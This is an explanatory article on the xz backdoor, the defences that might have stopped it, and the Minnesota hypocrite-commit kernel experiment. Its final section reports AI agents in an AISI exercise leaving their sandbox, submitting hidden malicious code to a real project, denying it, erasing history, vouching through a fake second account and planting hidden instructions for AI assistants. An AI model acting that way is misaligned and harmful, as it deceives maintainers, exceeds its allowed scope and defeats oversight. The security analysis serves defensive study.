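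The danger from these copies is small, since an attacker would need the private key and a container that ran the modified sshd and accepted connections from outside. Docker describes SSH servers in containers as rare. The larger problem is that people who build new images on top of old ones can inherit the library without choosing it. Debian's explanation helps people who read the label, but an automated build that specifies an old image will still fetch it.

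## Which defences would have stopped it

Every step of the attack had to work, so breaking any one of them would have stopped it. In April 2024, soon after the discovery, Lins and colleagues divided the attack into building trust, preparation, injecting the backdoor, deployment and exploitation, and looked for known practices that would have interrupted each stage. They call their answers preliminary and expect other routes to stay open even if projects adopt everything they suggest. The LWN article on which AlecTavi commented puts it more bluntly: without this route, "the attacker would have chosen another". A defence is therefore worth more if the attacker's next best plan would have been much harder to carry out or easier to notice.

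### Building from the repository

The altered build-to-host.m4 was only in Tan's tarballs. A distribution that built from the Git repository, or from the archive GitHub automatically makes from it, would have received the two planted test files but nothing to unpack them.

Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing server programs depend on. Only 10 used the automatic archive. The researchers could not trace the source of another 9, and the rest used separately uploaded tarballs or other download sites.

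GitHub's automatic archives carry no signature from the developer, so a distribution that uses them has to trust GitHub. Malka thinks this is the smaller risk, because an attacker would have to break into GitHub, while a dishonest maintainer can upload any tarball. Some projects don't have a public repository. The maintainer of the mail server Postfix, whom Lins and colleagues quote, would "never ever want to share" code before releasing it.

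Some packages are hard to build from Git because they depend on each other in a circle. Building xz from Git requires Autoconf, one of the Autotools, and building Autoconf requires xz. The release tarball contains a finished configure script, so xz can be built from it without Autoconf. NixOS, the distribution Malka works on, often builds from GitHub's archives, but for this reason it built xz from the tarball and shipped the malicious version.

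Tan could have responded by putting the trigger in a tracked build file, such as configure.ac. Anyone who read the commits could then have seen it, and it would have stayed in the project's history. That would have made the attack riskier for Tan, though perhaps not by much. The full stop that disabled the Landlock sandbox was in a tracked file for over a month, and Collin removed it only after Freund's warning.

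### Comparing the tarball with the repository

Distributions that want to keep using tarballs could check them against the repository. Somebody proposed this for NixOS, but Malka thinks a plain comparison wouldn't work, because legitimate tarballs often differ from their repositories.

On his blog Optimized by Otto, the Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen shows how large the difference is for xz 5.8.1, a clean release. The tarball adds a configure script of 26,434 lines, two other generated files of 11,524 and 8,488 lines, and a genuine build-to-host.m4 of 274 lines. A packager checking 5.6.0 would have been looking for a few dozen altered lines in a similar amount of text.

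Kekäläinen concluded that a diligent packager could not reasonably have found the malicious changes. The commit with the test files looked no worse than ordinary sloppy work. The one visible oddity in the build file was its serial number, 30, while the copies in other Debian packages were numbered 3, 5a or 5b. He thinks checking every such file against other packages would take far too much work.

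He is probably right about people, but a program could do this job. Distributions already hold many copies of the same GNU macros, and a script could flag any copy that matches no published version. Some projects change macros for good reasons, so somebody would still have to read the flagged differences, which for build-to-host.m4 would have been a few dozen lines. Regenerating the build files inside the unpacked tarball would have been a weaker defence, because the Autotools would probably have kept Tan's copy of build-to-host.m4, which had the higher serial number.

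The database project PostgreSQL avoids the problem by making its tarballs reproducible. Anyone can generate the archive from the repository and get exactly the same file, so any difference is suspicious. But a project's maintainers have to set this up, and in early 2024 the person making xz's tarballs was Tan, who could have put it off indefinitely.

### Reproducible builds

Many distributions have worked for years to make their builds reproducible bit for bit, so outsiders can check that nobody tampered with a program on the distribution's build machines.

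Reproducible builds would not have exposed the backdoor. They let an outsider build a program from the same source as the distribution and check that the two copies match. Tan had altered a build file in the release tarball before the distribution received it, so both copies would have contained the payload and matched. The check only detects tampering that happens after the distribution receives the source.

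Comparing the program built from the release tarball with one built from an independent source, GitHub's automatic archive of the same version, would expose the backdoor. The extra files in a clean tarball only save the packager work, so both sources produce the same program even though they differ by tens of thousands of lines. If the tarball is backdoored, only the program built from it contains the payload. Comparing the finished programs therefore avoids the harmless differences that make it impractical to compare the sources.

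Malka tried this on NixOS. His method builds xz from the tarball early on, as NixOS has to, builds it again from GitHub's archive once Autoconf is available, and compares the two copies of liblzma. The copies were identical for both a clean version and the backdoored one. The backdoored version's copies matched because the hidden script adds its payload only when building Debian or RPM packages, which NixOS doesn't do.

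Malka then set RPM_ARCH, one of the signs of an RPM build that the script looked for, and the copies differed. The copy from the tarball was 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the other, and had three more names in its symbol table, including _get_cpuid, the payload's entry point. He admits in a footnote that his title, which says NixOS could have detected the backdoor, is "a little bit catchy". The same comparison would have worked on Debian or Fedora if they had run it under their normal packaging conditions.

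The method requires packages that build reproducibly. Malka rebuilt the basic set of NixOS packages from 17 dates between 2017 and 2023, and xz was reproducible every time. On 12 of those dates, one or two other packages weren't, but they were usually the same ones, so a distribution could leave them out. The distribution would have to build each package a second time and have someone investigate when the results differ.

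The comparison has two weaknesses. If Tan had put the trigger in the repository, both builds would have contained the payload and matched. The first copy of xz, which the system uses to unpack source code, could also corrupt the second build so that the results look the same. This is a version of an attack that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described, in which a compiler secretly passes a backdoor on to programs it builds. Malka considers such an attack extremely difficult here, which seems fair.

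### Provenance records

A provenance record is a signed statement of where a file came from, including the source version, the machine that built it and the instructions it followed. Lins and colleagues suggest publishing these records in a transparency log, a list that anyone can check. Each entry would hold a fingerprint of the released file and a reference to the source version. If someone stole a maintainer's key and published a false release, the real maintainer would see an entry they didn't recognise.

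Nobody stole a key in the xz case, so a log alone would have correctly recorded that Tan made the tarball. The log would be more useful if distributions accepted only tarballs that a hosting service had built automatically from the repository. Lins and colleagues also recommend this, because the code that makes the tarball would then be open to inspection. Tan would have had to alter that code, but this would have been quite easy in xz, because on GitHub such code is normally in the .github directory, which Collin never reviewed.

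Provenance records are also hard to use in practice. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of 12 participants from six US government agencies. The participants valued in-toto, a system for signed statements about each step of a build, but wanted a simpler version. Some reported success with isolated builds, which produce the same output whatever machine they run on. One participant warned that a secure build process can still produce dangerous software.

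### Keeping test files out of the build

*Build Code is Still Code* proposes isolating the phases of a build and tries this out with Foreman, a 177-line Python prototype. The user lists the commands for each phase and the directories that phase must not open. Foreman runs the phases and checks file access times to see what each one opened.

For xz, the researchers wrote one rule, that compiling must not touch tests/files. Foreman gave two warnings, which named exactly the two files Tan had planted. Writing the rule didn't require knowing how the attack worked, and the rule would be reasonable for almost any project.

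The configure phase is harder to restrict. xz's configure also opens the project's test files, so the same rule would have raised dozens of false alarms there. Tan's scripts ran during both configure and compilation, so Tan could have unpacked the object during configure and left it somewhere the compiler was allowed to read. Tan could also have hidden the payload in a different kind of binary file. Release tarballs of xz contain compiled translations, and the German one in 5.8.1 is almost 30 kilobytes, about the size of the compressed payload. The researchers plan to infer the rules automatically, because a mistake in a handwritten rule could let an attack through.

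### A second reviewer

GitHub can block changes to a project's main branch until a second person approves them. Tan pushed the commit with the planted files directly, without opening a pull request where others could discuss it before it was merged. Under a second-reviewer rule, Collin would probably have approved the commit, because it added two binary files with a plausible description to a directory full of similar files, and it came from a colleague of two years. The rule also wouldn't have covered the tarball, which isn't a commit.

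The change to the fuzzing settings did get a second approval, which shows that such an approval can be a weak safeguard. An OSS-Fuzz program labels a proposal "ready to merge" if it comes from a listed contact who has contributed to that project before. Tan met both conditions, and the change was merged quickly. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of their projects OSS-Fuzz tests.

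A more specific rule might have helped more. Lins and colleagues would prefer projects to store the commands that create test files, and run them when the tests run, instead of storing the binary files themselves. On 9 March Tan claimed that the new files came from random data with a constant seed. Under this rule, Tan would have had to supply the generator, which anyone could have run. Tan could have hidden the payload in the generator as a long table of numbers, but a reviewer could have asked what the table was for. The project's many handmade files would need to be converted or exempted, and an attacker could hide data in exempt files.

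The main objection is that there may be nobody to review changes. Przymus and Durieux describe xz as a low-traffic project with a single developer and about 10 active people in its chat channel. An attacker with several false identities could also use one of them as the second reviewer. At the US government meeting, one participant said that nobody was really reading open-source code.

Lins and colleagues propose paying maintainers, who would then have more time for reviews and less reason to hand critical tasks to people they can't fully trust. A maintainer with a secure income would also cost more to bribe. Payment would have dealt with Collin's situation in 2022 more directly than any technical measure, but the proposal leaves open who should pay and how to choose among thousands of small projects.

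### Identity checks and behaviour monitoring

Tan became a maintainer without anyone in the project knowing Tan's real identity. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could require proof of identity before promoting a contributor. Debian's developers, like NetBSD's, already meet in person and sign each other's keys, and the European Union has rules for digital identities that work across borders. As with NetBSD's checks, a government could get past these by supplying a real person or a stolen identity.

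Identity checks also put honest contributors at risk. Some maintain privacy tools that certain governments oppose, and revealing their names could expose them to legal action or worse. Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, interviewed seven maintainers from Alpine, Arch, Debian, Ubuntu and Wolfi. All seven were hostile to identity checks, which they thought would conflict with their communities' norms and probably wouldn't work. Some participants at the US government meeting were more favourable and reported that some organisations already check every open-source maintainer's identity. Others answered that open source relies on reputation and development that anyone can watch.

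Welsh and colleagues would monitor contributors' behaviour. They collected xz's commits, issues and mailing list messages from 2008 to 2025 and looked for warning signs. They measured the size of Tan's changes and how central Tan was in a network linking authors to the files they had changed. Tan's centrality had peaks around the times of the malicious commits. They also plotted Tan's working hours, but concede that these alone prove little because Tan had submitted harmless code at odd hours too.

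They propose a system that compares the project at two dates and selects

S = S_R ∩ S_I

Here S_R is the set of files involved in new relationships between developers stronger than some threshold, and S_I is the set of files over which a developer has newly gained more than a threshold amount of influence. The files in both sets would get more thorough testing, so nobody would have to inspect everything.

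The researchers have not built the system or set its thresholds, which are hard to choose. The standard deviation of Tan's changes per file was almost four times their average size, so even one person's work can vary widely. Any successful new maintainer also gains influence and forms new relationships. The system draws its files from the repository, so it could have selected the two test files but never the altered build file. Tan could also have kept the numbers down by splitting large changes into small ones. At best, monitoring might help a project decide where to focus its limited reviewing time.

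### Malware scanning

Vu and colleagues also tested six open-source scanning tools. They collected malicious code from earlier attacks, planted similar code in real packages, and compared the results with those for well over a thousand Wolfi packages that they assumed were harmless. The table shows the five tools they ran on the source code of known malware. A single alert counted as a detection, and some tools couldn't process every sample.

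| Tool | Malicious samples it flagged | Harmless projects it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit4Mal (Python only) | 4 of 10 | 286 of 891 |
| Malcontent | 16 of 30 | 934 of 1,856 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 29 of 30 | 1,046 of 1,775 |
| Packj | 18 of 29 | 790 of 1,183 |
| VirusTotal | 22 of 30 | 59 of 1,855 |

VirusTotal did best on this set, but it depends on having seen malware before. When the researchers injected malicious code into real projects and packaged the results, it detected only 9 of the 30 packages. This test is closer to the xz case, in which Red Hat searched VirusTotal and found no match. Malcontent can now detect the xz backdoor because its developers updated its rules after the attack. Three of the researchers work for Chainguard, the company behind Malcontent and Wolfi, but their results were unfavourable to Malcontent.

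The researchers also compared alerts between successive versions of 10 projects, where 10 of 40 comparisons should have raised an alarm. Malcontent caught 4 of those 10 and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 30. A tool called Capslock caught 6 and wrongly flagged 12.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a newer tool that runs the software instead of searching its code for known patterns. Lily fuzzes each new version for 10 minutes and records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input causes an unusual combination of requests that the previous version didn't produce for the same input. The researchers tested it on 13 projects, with 432 harmless and 13 backdoored commits, and 50 harmless and 50 backdoored releases. On average, it detected 90 percent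 of the backdoored commits and 83 percent of the backdoored releases. It wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of the harmless commits and 4.3 percent of the harmless releases.

These are good results, but backdoored releases are very rare. If 1 release in 10,000 contained a backdoor (an invented figure), Lily would probably catch it but also flag about 430 harmless releases. Its reports are under a dozen lines even for very large changes, so a distribution with paid staff might cope. Vu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the administrators of package collections wanted a false alarm rate below 0.01 percent. The maintainers they interviewed also worried about the price of commercial scanners and about who would have to read the alerts.

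Kokkonis and colleagues name three past attacks that Lily would probably have prevented, and xz isn't one of them. To trigger the backdoor, the fuzzer would have had to produce a login message with a valid signature from the attacker's private key, which it can't do by chance. Lily also derives its baseline of normal behaviour from the new version, so anything the payload did every time sshd started would have counted as normal.

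Language models can also compare compiled programs. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini on liblzma versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0. The models summarised the differences, then judged whether the new version was malicious. GPT-5 judged correctly from either model's summaries. GPT-5 mini judged correctly from GPT-5's summaries but called the library harmless when it relied on its own. The backdoor was famous by then, so the models may have learned about it in training, and a fairer test would use a backdoor that nobody had written about.

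### Limiting the damage

Some defences are designed for cases where a bad release gets through. Several maintainers interviewed by Vu and colleagues pointed to the slow release cycle of the major distributions, which leaves time for scrutiny. That slow cycle protected users of the stable versions from the xz backdoor. Some package managers now let users hold back each new release for a period, from a day to several weeks. A delay of less than five weeks wouldn't have helped against the xz backdoor, and waiting works only if somebody else runs the new version in the meantime and notices a problem.

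Lins and colleagues suggest running libraries such as liblzma in separate processes, as web browsers do with risky components. Code in liblzma could then not have changed sshd's table of addresses. The extra communication would slow programs down somewhat, but the bigger difficulty is designing the separation for each library. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on xz directly or indirectly. The systemd change, which kept liblzma out of sshd unless something needed it, was a much easier way to break this particular link.

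*MergeShuffle* (2026) describes a tool that rebuilds installed libraries based on how they are used. In its xz test, the researchers ran an SSH server with the backdoored liblzma, logged in normally, and rebuilt the library from that session. Afterwards, normal logins still worked and the backdoor login failed. An administrator would have to use every legitimate function before the rebuild, or risk removing rarely used ones. An attacker who knew about the tool could also try to mix the payload with code that every login needs.

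### What had changed by 2026

XZ Utils changed mostly in who controls it. The project's email address stopped forwarding messages to Tan on 30 March 2024, and its home page moved back to the site that only Collin can access. Collin has accepted donations through Liberapay since January 2025, but Finnish fundraising law bars him from accepting them from people in Finland. The project decided not to rewrite the repository's history, so the planted files remain in old commits. According to Tukaani, removing them would mainly have stopped antivirus warnings. Collin is still writing an article about the lessons of the attack and won't estimate when it will be ready.

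Collin also still publishes signed tarballs full of generated files, and Debian still uses them.

The maintainers Vu and colleagues interviewed all called the attack a turning point, but most distributions had changed little. Only Wolfi actively scanned for malware. When its scanner, Malcontent, raises a new serious alert, Wolfi blocks the package update until someone has reviewed it. The others mostly continued with reproducible builds and signatures, neither of which would have stopped Tan. Arch's switch to building xz from Git is more relevant, and Malka has proposed adding his comparison to NixOS.

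In autumn 2025, Kekäläinen knew of no system in Debian that checks whether its copies of source tarballs come from the original projects. Debian's own Git server hosted about 93 percent of its source packages, but Debian's rules don't require this, and some important packages, including the command shell Bash, weren't there. More developers were using tag2upload, a service that helps keep the repository and the uploaded package the same. Kekäläinen has proposed that Debian encourage automatic testing and review of changes before upload. Debian is run by volunteers who value their freedom to work as they like, so he expects that a shared way of working will require a change of attitude as well as new tools.

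US policy moved towards provenance records and then away from them. A 2021 presidential order required companies that sell software to the federal government to list its components. In 2023, CISA introduced a form on which a chief executive declares that the company follows secure practices. A 2025 order required machine-readable proof of where software came from, but a later order that year withdrew this requirement. The form was still in use in July 2025, when Hamer and colleagues held their meeting. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets mandatory security requirements for software manufacturers.

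These rules are aimed at companies, and xz was one volunteer's hobby project. A vendor that shipped 5.6.0 could have truthfully signed the form. Participants at the July 2025 meeting reported that vendors still resisted handing over full component lists. One said that some companies had made their projects open source to avoid providing the proof.

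## The experiment that sent flawed patches to the Linux kernel

Reviewers couldn't read the test files that hid the xz payload, so the attack shows little about how well they judge code they can read. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to test this by emailing small patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They believed that each patch contained a hidden flaw, and their paper gave the impression that reviewers had approved all of them. Kernel developers investigated in 2021 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion.

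### How a small fix can complete a vulnerability

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu call such a patch a hypocrite commit. It fixes a real but minor problem and creates a more serious one. This is possible because a vulnerability usually needs several conditions at once, and a large program has many places where all but one are already present. Wu and Lu call these places immature vulnerabilities.

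They concentrated on use-after-free bugs, in which a program frees a block of memory and then keeps using it. By then the block may hold something else, possibly data that an attacker chose. The bug requires code that frees the memory, code that uses it, and an execution order in which the use comes after the free. If two of these conditions already exist, a patch only has to add the third.

An accidental case from the kernel shows how innocent a flawed patch can look. The kernel counts how many parts of the code still need a device and frees the device's memory when the count reaches zero. Somebody noticed that one function didn't lower the count when it failed to register a device, and added a line to lower it. But the new line brought the count to zero, which freed the memory, and another function then tried to free it again. The bug stayed in the kernel for five years.

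Wu and Lu's tools found more than 30,000 places where the kernel frees memory but keeps a pointer to it. The kernel's rules for stable releases require a patch to fix a real bug, so its developers usually refuse patches that only remove one condition of a possible future bug. Wu and Lu recommended accepting some of these patches for the riskiest places. The developers replied that they would fix code only when it went wrong.

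The imagined attacker can be anyone with an email account except a maintainer. The attacker can send only changes of under 30 lines, and a maintainer has to approve each one. The maintainers are assumed to be honest but short of time, and they may use simple tools that search code for known kinds of mistakes.

To choose their own patches, Wu and Lu used a program to list candidate places, read through 200 of them, and picked three that looked complicated enough to hide a flaw. One patch would print an error message, another would fix a memory leak, and the last would correct a count like the one above. Each changed fewer than five lines. All this took one researcher less than a week.

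### Conflicting accounts of the result

Wu and Lu (2020) write in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they emailed the incorrect patches and waited for a maintainer to reply with something like "looks good". They then immediately pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supplied a correct one. They say that the maintainers agreed in all three cases and that no incorrect patch ever entered a Linux repository. From this account, a reader could conclude only that three flawed patches had passed review.

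The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, compared this with the public emails. Its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021) lists five patches sent under two false names, "James Bond" and "George Acosta".

| Sent (Minnesota time) | Name | First reply | Outcome according to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
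| 4 August | Bond | None | Belonged to a different project; the maintainer ignored it because the name was known to be false |
| 9 August | Bond | 7 hours | Copied an earlier bad patch; maintainers rejected it |
| 20 August, 22:12 | Acosta | 7 days | Correct; the maintainer merged it |
| 20 August, 22:44 | Acosta | 4.5 hours | A reviewer saw that it was wrong and suggested changes, which the sender ignored |
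| 21 August | Bond | 6 days | The driver's maintainer found it wrong and suggested a correction; the sender apologised |

The merged patch added an error message to a driver. Wu and Lu had meant it to contain a use-after-free bug, but they had misunderstood how the kernel handles such drivers. They asked about the patch after the maintainer had accepted it and learned that it was valid. Their claim that no incorrect patch entered the repository was therefore true, but one of their three examples of a flawed patch was actually correct.

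The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches in the study, one of them valid, because it omits the one from 4 August. It also describes all four as stopped in review, which contradicts the board's record of the merged patch. The board's account is better supported because it gives the identifier under which that patch entered the repository.

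The board concluded that kernel developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch and that review had "worked as intended". Several board members maintain the kernel, so they had an interest in that conclusion. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted Wu and Lu's paper, said developers turned down the three buggy patches for various reasons, "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves" (IEEE S&P, 2021). Rejecting a patch for an unrelated reason still keeps the flaw out, but it is not evidence that anyone would notice the flaw in a tidier patch.

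The name "James Bond" also helped the reviewers less than it should have. Kernel developers had recognised it as false by 10 August, but another maintainer gave the Bond patch of 21 August an ordinary, courteous review. Evidently the warning had either not reached that maintainer or not mattered to them.

### What the missing consent did to the evidence

Wu and Lu didn't ask the kernel's developers for permission, and consulted their university's ethics board only after finishing the study. Several security researchers objected in a letter to the conference, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study had involved experimenting on people. Wu and Lu disguised the code in the paper so that nobody could identify the maintainers, which also kept readers from looking up the maintainers' replies.

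The paper's four conference reviewers rated it among the top 5 percent of submissions. The conference doesn't require reviewers to examine source code, and it looked into the individual patches only after the public dispute in April 2021. It then found that the paper's description was ambiguous and in some cases misleading, and that the experiments didn't convincingly support the paper's main claims.

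Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April. They gave the lack of consent and the flawed method as reasons, and didn't mention the error about the valid patch. They wrote that researchers should first get the agreement of a project's leaders. A blind test would still be possible if the leaders didn't warn the reviewers. IEEE S&P suggested a controlled experiment on a simulated project, which would have let the researchers send many more patches and know beforehand which ones were really flawed. But volunteers in a simulation know they are being studied, and may read more carefully than a tired maintainer.

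### What three patches can show

With the valid patch and the unrelated one removed, reviewers received three flawed patches and accepted none. Let q be the probability that they accept a flawed patch of this kind. The probability that they reject three in a row is then

(1 − q)^3

If reviewers accepted 63 percent of such patches, they would still reject all three about 5 percent of the time. By the usual statistical standard, the result is therefore consistent with reviewers who never accept such patches and with reviewers who accept more than half of them. If all three had passed, as originally reported, the acceptance rate could still have been as low as 37 percent. Showing that reviewers accept fewer than 1 in 20 would take 59 rejections and no acceptances.

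Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, also objected that three submissions are too few for meaningful statistics. He suspected that they were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to get. Wu and Lu chose the patches by hand, looking for ones that would be hard to catch, but they misjudged one and copied another from a patch that the maintainers already knew.

The experiment didn't produce an accepted flawed patch, though a single one would have been enough to prove that a stranger can deliberately get a flaw past kernel reviewers. The 138 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that Wu and Lu collected, all introduced by honest developers in small patches, had already shown that flawed patches get through review.

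### Which flaws escape review

The paper's most quoted figures come from such honest mistakes. Wu and Lu gathered use-after-free bugs from January 2015 to August 2020 and divided them into those that maintainers caught during review and those that entered the kernel and came to light later. They defined

catch rate = caught / (caught + missed)

| What made the flaw hard to see | Catch rate |
|---|---|
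| Baseline for comparison | 56.6% |
| It was in error-handling code, which rarely runs | 42.0% |
| Two names referred to the same memory | 38.4% |
| A function freed the memory without its name suggesting so | 36.3% |
| It depended on the timing of two pieces of code running at once | 19.4% |

The researchers had only nine cases of another kind, in which the program chooses which function to call while it is running, and reviewers had caught five of them.

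Wu and Lu treat these rates as upper limits because nobody has found all the bugs that reviewers missed. The count of caught bugs is probably incomplete too, since a maintainer may reject a clumsy patch without mentioning the flaw, so the true rates could be higher or lower. The ranking of the kinds of bug is also uncertain. Reviewers caught flaws in error-handling code more often than the other three kinds, but when Wu and Lu measured how long each kind survived in the kernel, error-handling flaws ranked second for stealth. The firmest result is that timing bugs are the hardest to detect, because they ranked first on both measures.

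As the paper points out, an attacker can choose the kind of flaw and try again after a rejection. If reviewers catch a share c of the attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k gets through is 1 − c^k. At least one of three attempts would succeed 82 percent of the time at the baseline rate and 99 percent for timing bugs. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because maintainers remember bad patches and suspicious names. An attacker would need new identities and new mistakes, but these take little effort when each patch is only a few lines.

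### The audit of the university's earlier patches

The group had also sent the kernel roughly 400 bug fixes under real names since 2018. On 6 April 2021, seven months after its last patches, it sent new patches of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer and a member of the board, took them for another experiment and on 20 April asked the community to reject everything from the university. The University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) explains that they came from a separate project, which looked for bugs that other people's patches had introduced. The university later conceded that the patches were poor but maintained that the group had sent them in good faith. Kroah-Hartman's suspicion was therefore probably mistaken, but it was understandable because a careless patch can look the same as a deliberately bad one.

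Developers then re-reviewed 435 earlier commits. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 people whom the board thanked for this work.

| Result of the second review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| To be reverted and, where necessary, replaced | 39 |
| Wrong, but other developers had already fixed or reverted them | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code was gone | 12 |
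| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Wrong, and reverted at the author's request | 1 |

The 39 include the valid "George Acosta" patch, which the board wanted removed because the kernel doesn't accept contributions under false names. Excluding that patch, the obsolete commits and the old ones leaves 413. Of these, 64, or about 15 percent, were wrong when maintainers accepted them, and nobody had yet noticed the errors in 38 of those.

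This is better evidence about ordinary review than the experiment is, because it covers hundreds of patches that maintainers handled without suspicion. But it measures the share of accepted patches that were wrong, whereas an attacker would want to know the share of wrong patches that reviewers accept. The figure could be 15 percent whether reviewers saw few bad patches and accepted nearly all of them or saw many and rejected most. A wrong fix also isn't necessarily exploitable.

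The audit depended on knowing whose work to review. It missed a visiting student's account, which had sent four patches, until the university pointed this out. Kees Cook (2021), a board member, thanked the group for the correction. Maintainers had accepted none of the four patches, so the omission did no harm, but an attacker wouldn't have disclosed the account.

### How this differs from xz

The kernel patches came from strangers, whereas Tan had contributed good work for two years before planting anything. The attacker Wu and Lu imagined is closer to Tan in October 2021 than to Tan in 2024. Their figures suggest that maintainers' patches are less likely to introduce vulnerabilities by accident, but that some still do. Maintainers wrote 47.8 percent of a sample of 500 small kernel patches and 37.3 percent of the small patches that introduced known vulnerabilities. Closely reviewing only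 strangers' work would have missed more than a third of those.

Reviewers could also read every line of the kernel patches. The flaws were hard to see because they depended on the surrounding code, such as a function elsewhere that still needed the memory a patch freed. More time, better tools or a reviewer who knew the driver could have helped, and on 20 August a reviewer found a flaw in less than five hours. More time spent on the xz commits would have revealed little, because the planted files were unreadable.

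Finally, a use-after-free bug does not by itself give an attacker access. Wu and Lu admit that theirs might not have been exploitable. Even if it was, an attacker would still have had to write a program to exploit it, and anyone else who found the bug could have done the same. Tan's payload was a finished backdoor that only the holder of one private key could use. However, a planted bug is easier to deny. The sender of the last Bond patch apologised for a mistake and the exchange ended there, but no honest mistake could explain the xz test files once Freund had unpacked them.

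## AI agents that tried to get malicious code accepted in 2026

Wu and Lu wrote their kernel patches by hand and sent them under two false names. In July 2026 an AI agent, a language model that works on its own by running commands and reading the results, submitted harmful code to a real open-source project. It also used invented people to argue for the code, although nobody had asked it to do either.

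### The July incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well new models can attack computer networks. It gives an agent a simulated network and a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one such exercise with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers normally use to stop their models from helping with attacks.

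Claude Mythos 5, made by Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates may not be comparable. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI doesn't establish that the two models worked under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

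Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent, which spent 34 hours on its attempt, according to The Hacker News. It had searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a project whose name happened to match the theme. This led it to a second developer, who also had no connection with AISI. The agent planned to put harmful code into one developer's software, mistakenly expecting an automatic update to carry it into the simulated network.

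The agent's pull request contained a working bug fix with harmful code hidden alongside it. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent posted a denial, rewrote its commit history to remove the evidence, and used a second account to vouch for the code, as if another person had examined it. It then went back to the first account and posted thanks for this supposedly outside opinion. The agent also replaced the harmful code twice after people had spotted it, but the maintainer closed the pull request.

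AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code, while The Hacker News gives more credit to the bystander. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have rejected the code without the bystander's warning. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases it was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

The agent also sent files directly to the maintainers under invented names, and left hidden instructions on GitHub for the AI assistants that many programmers use. The xz attack had no equivalent of these hidden instructions. AI assistants read text that a person may never see, so a maintainer who uses one to help with review gives an attacker another way in.

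### Whether the agent treated the maintainer as real

AISI blames part of the behaviour on its own test, because the task was very hard and a faulty prompt in some runs implied that no solution existed within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI concedes that it had not specifically told the agents to leave people on the internet alone.

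In its written reasoning, the Mythos 5 agent called the maintainer a "persona", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly the model held to this view. They restarted the task in a simulation, just before the agent submitted its code, and added to its notes up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

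With enough of these statements in its notes, Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer when the researchers asked it separately whether the attack would harm a real person. Its answers therefore predicted its conduct poorly, which is a problem for anyone vetting an agent by asking it questions. It also had weak reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it cited the project's instruction file for an AI assistant, though many human programmers have such files. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training process.

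### How this differs from the pressure on Collin

The agent's second account outwardly resembles Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, the strangers who pressed Collin in 2022. In both cases, an unknown account appeared at a convenient moment and supported what looked like someone else's request. The evidence is much stronger in the AISI case, because the institute has the agent's full record and knows that one agent ran both accounts.

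Kumar and Ens complained that the project was slow, which was partly true and which Collin could not have refuted by reading a file. They never had to defend a particular piece of code, whereas the agent's second account vouched for code that anyone could open, and a bystander did. The 2022 emails also played on Collin's sense of duty for two months while Tan sent useful patches. The agent asked for everything within a day and a half and had no earlier work to point to.

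The agent's denial is closer to what Tan did in March 2024, when Tan blamed the Valgrind errors on the compiler. Tan had two years of good work behind that explanation and released a real fix with it. An account a few hours old has neither, and a reader who has just found malicious code has little reason to believe its denial.

### The September simulations

On 28 September AISI published results from its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All the tests ran in a simulation, again with the classifiers off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, an attack through software that the target depends on, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. The task did not call for such an attack. Astra still occasionally carried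 one out after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

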